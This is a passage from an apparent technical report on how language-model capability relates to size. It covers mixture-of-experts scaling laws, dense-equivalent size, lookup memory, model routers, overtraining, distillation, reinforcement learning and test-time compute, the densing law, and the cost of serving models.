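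Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted one formula to more than 280 dense and MoE models. For any given number of experts, it has the same form as the Chinchilla law, with N as the number of active parameters. The table shows the best use of 10^22 FLOP under this formula. The numbers of active parameters and tokens come from the paper, and the total parameters and losses are calculated from its equations.

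| Experts per layer | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 2.158 |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 82 billion | 116 billion | 2.107 |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 266 billion | 137 billion | 2.070 |

With 32 experts, the model has 14 times as many parameters as the dense model but does a third less computation per token. A dense model would need about 3.5 times the training compute to reach the same loss. The largest model used to derive the formula had 5 billion total parameters, so the exact figures for the larger models are uncertain.

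The advantage of routing changes when memory limits the model's total size. Abnar and colleagues found that a model with a fixed total number of parameters has a best level of sparsity, beyond which too few parameters are active. This level rises with the model's total size and falls with the compute budget. Their closing summary gives the opposite direction for compute, but the results of Ludziejewski and colleagues support the main analysis. With 80 GB of memory, Ludziejewski and colleagues recommend at least 32 experts for a budget of 10^21 FLOP, 16 for 10^22, 8 for 10^23 and a dense model for 10^24.

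An MoE model can still reach lower loss than a dense model of the same total size. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and two MoE models with the same total, one with two experts per layer and one with four. All three used the same training compute. The MoE models used 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, so they could train on more tokens, and they reached lower loss. A developer can therefore also use routing to improve a model without making it larger.

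Tian and colleagues express the benefit as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. In their formula, the leverage depends on the share of experts that process each token, the granularity and the training compute. With 3.1% of experts active and a granularity of 12, the formula gives a leverage of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^22, and would give 11.5 at 10^24 if the trend continued that far.

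Under the formula, the leverage also levels off as experts are added. At 10^22 FLOP, doubling the number of experts raises it from 7.2 to 9.4, but even an unlimited number would raise it only to about 14. All of these figures are extrapolations, because the experiments behind the formula used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 11,000 times that amount.

*Kimi K2* reports experiments that Moonshot used to design a very large model. Moonshot kept eight active experts in small test models and varied the sparsity, which is the total number of experts divided by the number of active ones. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with sparsities of 8, 16 and 32 needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much compute as a model with a sparsity of 48. Each doubling from 8 to 32 saved about 17% of the compute. Sparser models would probably have had lower loss, but Moonshot stopped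 at 48 because they would have been harder to engineer.

Designers also have to decide how to divide computation between the experts and attention. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the best split depends on sparsity as well as on the compute budget. Tian and colleagues found that the loss barely changed when attention took anywhere from 20% to 50% of the computation. The amount of attention can have a larger effect on running costs. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 half as many attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel) as DeepSeek-V3 has. Doubling the number would have lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2% but raised the computation for a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

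### Calculating a dense-equivalent size

A dense-equivalent size combines an MoE model's total and active parameter counts into one number. To calculate it, researchers predict the MoE model's loss from a scaling law, then find the size of the dense model that would have the same loss after training on the same data.

Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a model with eight experts per layer, 683 million active parameters and 3.3 billion in total. Their formula predicts a loss of 2.579 after 16 billion tokens. A dense model trained on the same tokens would need 1.19 billion parameters to match that loss. After only 1 billion tokens, the equivalent dense model has 726 million parameters, barely more than the active count. The extra experts have hardly begun to help at that point, since each is trained on only a fraction of the tokens. A model's dense-equivalent size therefore depends on how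 many tokens it is trained on.

Tian and colleagues tested their prediction by training an MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, alongside a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens, the two models' losses were within 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta's average score on 34 benchmarks was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0. Its dense-equivalent size was therefore about 6.1 billion parameters, roughly seven times its active count.

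People who lack a scaling law for a model often use a shortcut to estimate the size of the equivalent dense model: the square root of total × active parameters. The table compares this estimate with these results and with DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model that Tian and colleagues describe as comparable to a dense model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Total | Active | √(total × active) | Dense-equivalent size |
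|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 3.9 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | about 7 billion |
| Eight-expert model, 16 billion tokens | 3.3 billion | 0.68 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.19 billion |
| Eight-expert model, 1 billion tokens | 3.3 billion | 0.68 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.73 billion |

The shortcut's estimate is close for DeepSeekMoE, more than a third too low for Ling-mini-beta, and too high for the eight-expert model. The shortcut doesn't account for the amount of training or the design of the experts. Its estimate also rises by 41% with each doubling of total parameters, without limit, while the fitted laws level off.

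For DeepSeek-V3, the shortcut gives a dense-equivalent size of about 158 billion parameters, less than half that of the dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 at least matched the Llama model, though the two had different data and post-training. At frontier scale, the shortcut gives little more than a rough order of magnitude.

### Memorisation and reasoning

Even a correct dense-equivalent size describes only the average loss. Two models with the same loss can have different strengths, and sparsity seems to help memorization more than reasoning.

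*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared MoE and dense models on memorisation and reasoning. According to Abnar and colleagues' summary, memorisation kept improving with more experts, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. Those dense models do many times more computation per token. The result shows that an idle parameter contributes less to reasoning than an active one, but an MoE model may still be the better choice for the same amount of computation.

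Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned more accurately. Memorisation improved with more total parameters, while reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to total parameters. A developer that keeps adding experts without adding data can therefore improve a model's recall of facts while making it worse at solving problems.

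Abnar and colleagues found a similar but narrower weakness. At equal loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, but sparsity made no difference to scores in language understanding, commonsense reasoning or world knowledge. They suggest that sparse models do too little computation per token for tasks that depend on working through a text. When the models were allowed to write out their reasoning, the MoE models gained more than dense models with a similar active size, so longer answers can make up for some of the computation that sparsity removes.

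Ling-mini-beta's results on reasoning are mixed. It scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which was by far its largest loss. But it beat the dense model 29.8 to 23.7 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Reasoning covers many skills, and these results do not support a general rule that sparse models are bad at it. There is more consistent evidence on memory, which supports the claim that an MoE model's total parameters predict its factual recall better than its active parameters do.

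### Lookup memory

If much of what idle parameters do is store facts and phrases, a full neural network may be an inefficient way to store them. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method from DeepSeek, called Engram.

Engram is a very large table of learned number lists, which the model looks up by the last two or three tokens of the text, such as "Rio de Janeiro". Engram first merges variants that differ only in details such as capital letters. It then applies several hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a sequence of tokens into row numbers, and fetches those rows. Because different phrases can share a row, and one phrase can have several meanings, the model compares the fetched numbers with its current representation of the text and computes a gate, a number from 0 (none) to 1 (all) that sets how much of the entry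 to add. Only a few layers have such a table.

Cheng and colleagues tested how best to divide inactive parameters between experts and the table, keeping total parameters, active parameters and training compute the same in each comparison. The best models gave 20–25% of the inactive parameters to the table. For models with 9.9 billion total parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving most of the parameters to the table made the models worse, because a lookup cannot replace computation that depends on context.

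In a larger test, a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat an ordinary MoE model with the same total size and the same computation. It scored 3.4 points higher on the MMLU exam questions, as one would expect from a better memory, but its lead on the BBH reasoning tasks was even larger, at 5.0 points. On finding several pieces of information hidden in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the ordinary model. After examining the models' layers, Cheng and colleagues concluded that the early layers no longer had to piece together common names and phrases, which left more of the network for harder work. The results come from the developer, but the comparison is well controlled.

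The table is also easier to store than experts. An MoE router can't choose experts until the previous layers have run, so the experts have to be ready in fast memory. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can work them out in advance and fetch the rows from a server's ordinary memory while the chip computes earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues kept a table with 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and lost less than 3% of the speed. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) extends this approach to a pool of memory outside the GPUs.

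Engram is another way to increase total parameters with almost no extra computation. Cheng and colleagues kept a small MoE model fixed and enlarged Engram's table to about 13 billion parameters. The loss fell by a steady amount each time the table doubled in size. If such tables become common, total parameter counts will be harder to interpret, because a parameter in a table does less than one in an expert.

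### Routers between models

Routers between models work on whole queries, and they save money by sending the easy ones to a cheap model.

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per query, a large model costs 10, and 30% of queries are hard. The small model answers 95% of easy queries and 40% of hard ones correctly, while the large model answers 98% and 85%. Using the large model for everything gives 94% correct answers at 10 units per query. A perfect router, which sends only the hard queries to the large model, gives 92% at an average of 3.7 units. If the router mistakes a fifth of the hard queries for easy ones, accuracy falls to 89% and the average cost to 3.2 units. These mistakes save the operator money while giving users worse answers, so falling costs do not show that a router works well.

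*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on people's preferences between pairs of answers and, in some tests, cut costs by more than half without lowering quality. The savings depend on the mix of queries and the price gap between the models. *RouterEval* (2025), a benchmark for routers, treats adding more candidate models as its own form of scaling.

GPT-5's router shows how hard this is in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI trained it on measured correctness and on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. The router broke down for part of launch day in August 2025, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December 2025, it stopped automatic routing for users of the free plan and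 the cheapest paid plan. Those users then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

The router also increased computation for some users. Altman reported soon after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Most of them had previously used only a fast model, which needs less computation per answer. Whether routing saves money depends on which model users would otherwise have used.

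### What routing lets developers hold fixed

Routing inside a model usually comes with growth in total parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose main change in scale from its predecessor was an increase from 192 to 256 routed experts per layer. This added about 170 billion parameters, bringing the total to 688 billion, while the active count stayed at 33 billion. Kimi K2 went further, with more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but fewer active ones, although part of that reduction comes from having fewer attention heads.

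Developers can also use the compute that routing saves to activate more parameters per token. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, 2.7 times Kimi K2's total and 3.2 times its active count. The router picks a smaller share of the experts than in K2, 16 of 896 instead of 8 of 384, but the model uses a larger share of its parameters on each token. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure combines the effects of sparser expert selection, new forms of attention, better data and other changes.

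Routing tokens to experts lets a developer add parameters without adding computation per token, which gives it a reason to enlarge its models. A company that uses routing may therefore still be making its models larger. A developer that holds the total number of parameters fixed can also use routing to reduce the computation per token and train on more data, but this stops helping once too few parameters are active. Further improvement then has to come from the data, the training or the time the model spends on each answer.

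## Getting more from a model of fixed size

A developer can improve a model without adding parameters by training it on more text, training it on a stronger model's outputs, rewarding its successful attempts, or letting it compute longer before it answers. These methods have improved models' mathematics and coding far more than their factual knowledge, and how much they can improve a model depends partly on its size.

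### Overtraining

A developer that expects heavy use of a model may train it on far more text than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. This practice, called overtraining, lets a smaller model match a larger one. Training takes more computation, but the smaller model needs less for every token it processes afterwards.

The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much extra text a smaller model needs to match a larger one. With the corrected constants, halving Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters adds 0.022 to its predicted loss. Training on 2.6 times as many tokens would cancel this increase by cutting the data penalty from 0.075 to 0.053. The table repeats the calculation for other models that have to match Chinchilla's loss.

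| Parameters | Share of Chinchilla's size | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 100% | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 50% | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 |
| 21 billion | 30% | 13.5 trillion | 640 | 2.9 |
| 14 billion | 20% | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20 |
| 10.5 billion | 15% | no amount is enough | – | – |

The half-size model takes an extra 1.8 × 10^23 operations to train, but then uses 70 billion fewer operations for each token it processes. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, its total operations, including training, fall below those of the full-size model.

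Extra data can at most remove the data penalty entirely. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the smaller model's size penalty alone is larger than Chinchilla's size and data penalties combined, so no amount of text can close the gap. Training becomes prohibitively expensive well before a model is that small. The exact limit is uncertain, and the original, faulty constants would put it at 5.5% of Chinchilla's size instead of 15%.

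*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best model size for a given amount of use. A developer that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, can cut total computation by 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. The calculation uses the original constants, so the corrected ones would change the exact figures. It also assumes that the developer has enough good text and can predict demand before training.

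Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to check that such long training works. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and up to 1,000 for the others they trained that far. They concluded that they had no evidence for a "critical size", a proposed limit of about 30% of a Chinchilla-style model's size, below which a smaller model could never match it. But steadily falling loss doesn't rule out such a limit. In the Chinchilla formula, a small model's loss also falls forever, towards a floor that may be higher than the larger model's loss.

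They also found that formulas fitted to runs with ordinary amounts of data overestimated how much the extra tokens helped in very long runs, so the lower rows of the table are probably optimistic. Developers still overtrain heavily. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only from the token that came next in the text. If a sentence could plausibly continue in five ways, a student learns about all five from one example. Researchers still disagree about exactly why distillation helps.

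Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the benefit of distillation with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When training tokens were limited, a student did better with a teacher than without one. With enough tokens, ordinary training overtook distillation. The compute needed to reach that point rises with the student's size.

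Better teachers also helped only up to a point. Beyond that point, a stronger teacher made the student worse, apparently because its predictions were too hard for the student to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. By the usual approximations, a student with 7 billion parameters takes 42 billion operations per training token, and a teacher with 70 billion takes another 140 billion to produce its probabilities. Together that is 4.3 times the compute of training the student alone, not counting the teacher's training. A developer can reduce the compute per student by storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them for several students. But Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has to train a teacher for just one student would always do better to spend the compute on training the student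 directly.

Distillation therefore suits a company that already has a stronger model or wants one for other purposes. The teacher does not have to be much larger. In the experiments, the teacher affected the student's performance only through its own loss, whether it had reached that loss through size or more data. When the budget had to cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. At the frontier, though, a developer may have no stronger model to use as a teacher unless it builds a larger one.

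The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a broader version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need large models to rewrite training data into a better form for smaller ones.

A company could therefore sell models of constant size while enlarging one it keeps for internal use. This also makes training compute harder to define. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training data.

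### Reinforcement learning

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how far reinforcement learning can improve a model. They had models attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and compared each attempt's score with the average of the 16. If 4 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

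Khatri and colleagues found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model achieves 75% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times, so the last part of the gain takes much more compute.

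The study's longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a dense model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The training method also affected the ceiling, A. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 with no change in size. A disappointing RL run therefore does not prove that the model is too small.

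Model size also matters. Khatri and colleagues gave the same training to Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts, and it reached a higher ceiling than the smaller model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Scout overtook the smaller model after one sixth of the RL compute. The two models also differed in pretraining, so size may not explain the whole gap.

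Work from 2026 also suggests that the gains from RL depend on the base model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes an experiment on Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 models that led to this law:

log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C

L is the remaining error, and both the starting level E and the rate of improvement k depend on the number of parameters N. The *Primer* also reports a common view that current RL on problems with checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find. If that is right, what a small model learned in pretraining limits its gains from RL.

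Nobody knows exactly where those limits lie. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve flattens only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler rule fits about as well as a flattening curve: every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. This rule predicted scores reliably in mathematics at up to twice the compute used to fit it, but less reliably in coding and planning. Forecasts over that range are little help in predicting where a small model will stop improving.

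In reinforcement learning, as in pretraining, the best model size may grow with the compute budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best size follows a power law in training compute. If this holds for reasoning training in language models, a developer that keeps increasing RL compute will eventually do better with a larger model.

The broadest evidence on what post-training can do for a small model comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses scores for thousands of open-weight models released from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best attainable score at each size and date, defined as the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. The table shows the estimates for a model with 13 billion parameters.

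| Test | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions that need broad knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

Small models came close to a perfect score in mathematics but remained well behind larger ones on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models already scored near the best attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. Post-training could therefore improve those two skills much more than knowledge. The improvement in the table also includes the effects of better pretraining data and overtraining, so RL accounts for only part of it.

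### More computation per answer

Test-time compute can improve answers without further training. A model can reason at greater length, or it can make several attempts and choose one. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and has a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, ten attempts raise its chance of success to 65%. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, ten attempts raise the chance to just 1%. Extra attempts are also much less useful without a reliable way to check the answers.

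Snell and colleagues tested this trade-off in 2024, shortly before reasoning models became common. They gave a small model enough extra computing time to work on each problem that its total computation matched that of a model 14 times its size. The small model did better on problems where it already had a reasonable chance of success, but on the hardest problems, using the compute for pretraining usually worked better.

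Longer reasoning helps much less with facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 30 models with and without a reasoning mode on questions about increasingly obscure facts. Reasoning helped 18 of the 30, and the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones. Li argues that this is because reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but cannot supply facts it never stored.

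Some models did worse with reasoning turned on, by as much as 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes this largely to more refusals to answer, which the test counts as failures.

### Looped models

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it does more computation without storing more parameters. With four passes, a 24-layer model does about as much work per token as an ordinary 96-layer model of the same width. An MoE model instead stores more parameters without doing proportionally more computation per token.

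Ouro, a family of looped models from 2025, is the best-known large test of looping. Its developers trained versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and reported that these matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping improved a model's ability to combine and work with facts but did not increase how many it could store.

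Looping saves memory more than computation. With four passes, the smaller Ouro model uses roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters, in both training and use. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D would therefore understate its training compute by a factor of about four. If frontier developers adopted looping, computation per token could rise severalfold while their models' parameter counts stayed the same.

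### How GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading developer improving its models through post-training instead of a larger pretraining run. According to Epoch AI, this was possible mainly because post-training had used so little compute before. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute increases total training compute by only 2%, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples the total. Epoch AI estimates that after new reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

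OpenAI could in principle have kept post-training the smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. But this would have needed more tasks and data, which take time to prepare, and Anthropic's models were already outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI considers lower running costs another likely motive but is unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

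In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models from OpenAI and other developers used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Examples include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over the same period, the training compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year, but the largest runs did not reliably produce the best models.

Post-training could not keep improving models with so little added compute for long. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling it would add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.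 It acknowledged that shortages of good text or RL tasks might prevent this.

On this account, GPT-5 was a temporary response to prices and deadlines, not necessarily a decision by OpenAI to stop scaling. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because experiments also need compute. The figures for GPT-5 cover only the final training run, which can shrink while total research and development compute grows.

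### The densing law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how quickly developers are getting more capability from each parameter. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark scores. If a 4-billion-parameter model performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

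To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a curve that relates size to loss on test answers. They then used larger open models to fit a second curve that relates loss to benchmark scores. With these curves, they could work backwards from a model's score to a loss, and from that loss to a size.

They applied this to 29 open-weight base models and five benchmarks, which cover exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density rose exponentially:

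ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density among models released by day t, and A is about 0.007. Density therefore doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a later estimate of 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match one from a year earlier that was about eleven times its size. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, performed at least as well as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier.

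Part of the rise in density comes from additional training compute rather than better technique, because the reference models' effective size assumes training on 1 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The extra training alone would give the smaller model a density of about 2.9, equal to five months of progress under the law.

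Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the law also depends on the choice of tests. They found that compressing an existing model with common methods of distillation and pruning (removing parameters from a trained model) usually produced a smaller model with lower density than the original.

Li tested whether the same trend holds for factual recall, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The test fitted this equation to their scores on factual questions:

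accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

The coefficient β₂ is the monthly change in accuracy among models of the same size. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so a doubling raised it by about 4.5 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, models of a fixed size should have gained 1.29 points a month. They gained 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. Even the top of that interval is about a quarter of the predicted gain.

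Li also compared the scores that developers had published on four standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Open-weight models | Change at fixed size, in percentage points per month |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +1.99 |

Models of the same size improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence by itself because it covers only ten models, but it is consistent with the larger test.

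This result rules out applying the densing law to obscure facts. Li calls it a falsification of the law, but that is too broad. Xiao and colleagues derived the law mainly from tests of skill, and Li accepts that it holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions.

The difference arises because a model can reuse a method but has to store each arbitrary fact separately. A method for solving equations takes up limited space and works on an unlimited number of equations, so better training can find a more compact version of it. But if a model can infer only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Li cites estimates that models store about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so the year uses up the capacity of at least 2.5 to 4.5 parameters, no matter how good the training is.

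The test does not rule out all improvement in factual recall. A badly undertrained model, such as Gopher, has spare capacity, though most developers had presumably stopped undertraining their models that badly by the time Li's sample begins. Newer models may also refuse to answer more often when unsure, and Li's scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which could hide some real improvement.

### Whether size still predicts performance

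The computer scientist Sara Hooker asks whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she goes further, arguing that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing fast.

Hooker notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. She found the same pattern in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. She credits methods that add little training compute, including distillation, training on instructions and human preferences, step-by-step reasoning, and letting models look up documents.

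Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach quotes her as calling the results on practical tasks "murky or inconsistent". GPT-4.5's results in coding and mathematics fit this criticism fairly well.

A small model can use a lot of training compute. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters but was trained on far less text. Comparing a recent small model with an old large one therefore shows that parameter counts are a poor guide to capability across generations. It doesn't show that compute no longer matters, or that a larger model trained with today's methods would be no better.

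Zhang and colleagues tested the relationship more directly. They agree with Hooker that individual models are hard to predict, since base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than ones with less. But the best attainable score after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also described the best models of the next period well. The share of models that fell below the curve was within about 2 percentage points of the expected share.

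These four benchmarks include graduate-level science questions, on which Li found rapid improvement at fixed size. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues held pretraining compute constant, while Li held parameters constant, and overtraining increases compute without adding parameters. The two studies also covered different periods, and Li used scores that developers published themselves.

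Parameter counts may even have become more informative about performance among models released at about the same time. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly the best attainable score depends on size. Between the start and end of their data, the coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Part of that rise may reflect how badly early models did, because size can make little difference to scores when nearly every model fails a test.

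Hooker's case is strongest in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used earlier models to estimate the best math scores to expect from a given amount of pretraining compute, and later models kept exceeding those estimates. Forecasts based on compute alone would therefore have underestimated progress in mathematics.

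## Serving costs, and size estimates from price and speed

A developer has to consider what a model will cost to run before choosing its size. That cost depends on the hardware, so the most economical size changes as chips improve. Outsiders can also estimate a model's undisclosed parameter count from its price and speed.

### What limits generation

A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token needs a new forward pass. In each pass, the chips read the weights from memory, do the arithmetic and exchange results with one another. They also read the KV cache, which stores the numbers attention uses from every earlier token so that the chips don't have to calculate them again.

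Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds a cost model from these steps. For a dense model on one chip with a short text, it starts from this formula:

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, where p is the bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters and B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic, where b is the batch size (how many requests the chip handles together) and C is the chip's operations per second. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two.

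A model with 70 billion one-byte (8-bit) parameters takes up 70 GB, which fits on one H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023. NVIDIA (2023) lists 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The last figure relies on a shortcut for weights that are zero, and ordinary models reach about half of it. For each token, reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds and one user's arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip serving one user at a time would spend over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

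Batching removes most of this waste, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. Reading and arithmetic take equally long at a batch of about 295 requests. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the ideal cost falls from about $11.60 per million tokens for a single request to 4 cents for a batch of 295. Larger batches slow everyone down without saving money. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* that serving without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

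Batching doesn't lower the cost per token of reading the KV cache, since each request has its own cache. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters that stores about 360 KB per token of context. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 GB for each new token, which alone costs about $6 per million tokens. The weights take up 244 GB, so with more than about seven such requests in a batch, the caches take longer to read than the weights. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2.

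### Total parameters, active parameters and communication

An MoE model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters determine most of the arithmetic. The amount of reading depends on the batch. If the router picks one expert in s at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of b requests uses is:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Kimi K2 picks 8 of 384 experts, so s is 48. A single request uses 2% of the experts, a batch of 32 uses about half, and a batch of 256 uses practically all. An operator with many users therefore reads nearly the whole model on every pass, and must spread that reading over more requests than with a dense model. Pope's rule of thumb is a batch of at least 300 times the sparsity. For DeepSeek-V3, whose total parameter count is 18 times its active count, that means about 5,400 requests.

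Input tokens cost less to process than output tokens because the chips can work on a whole prompt at once. They read the weights once for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic becomes the main cost. The cost of input therefore depends mostly on active parameters, while the cost of output also depends on total parameters and context length. Erdil calculates that input should cost about a third as much as output for a model like Llama 3 70B, which is roughly the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

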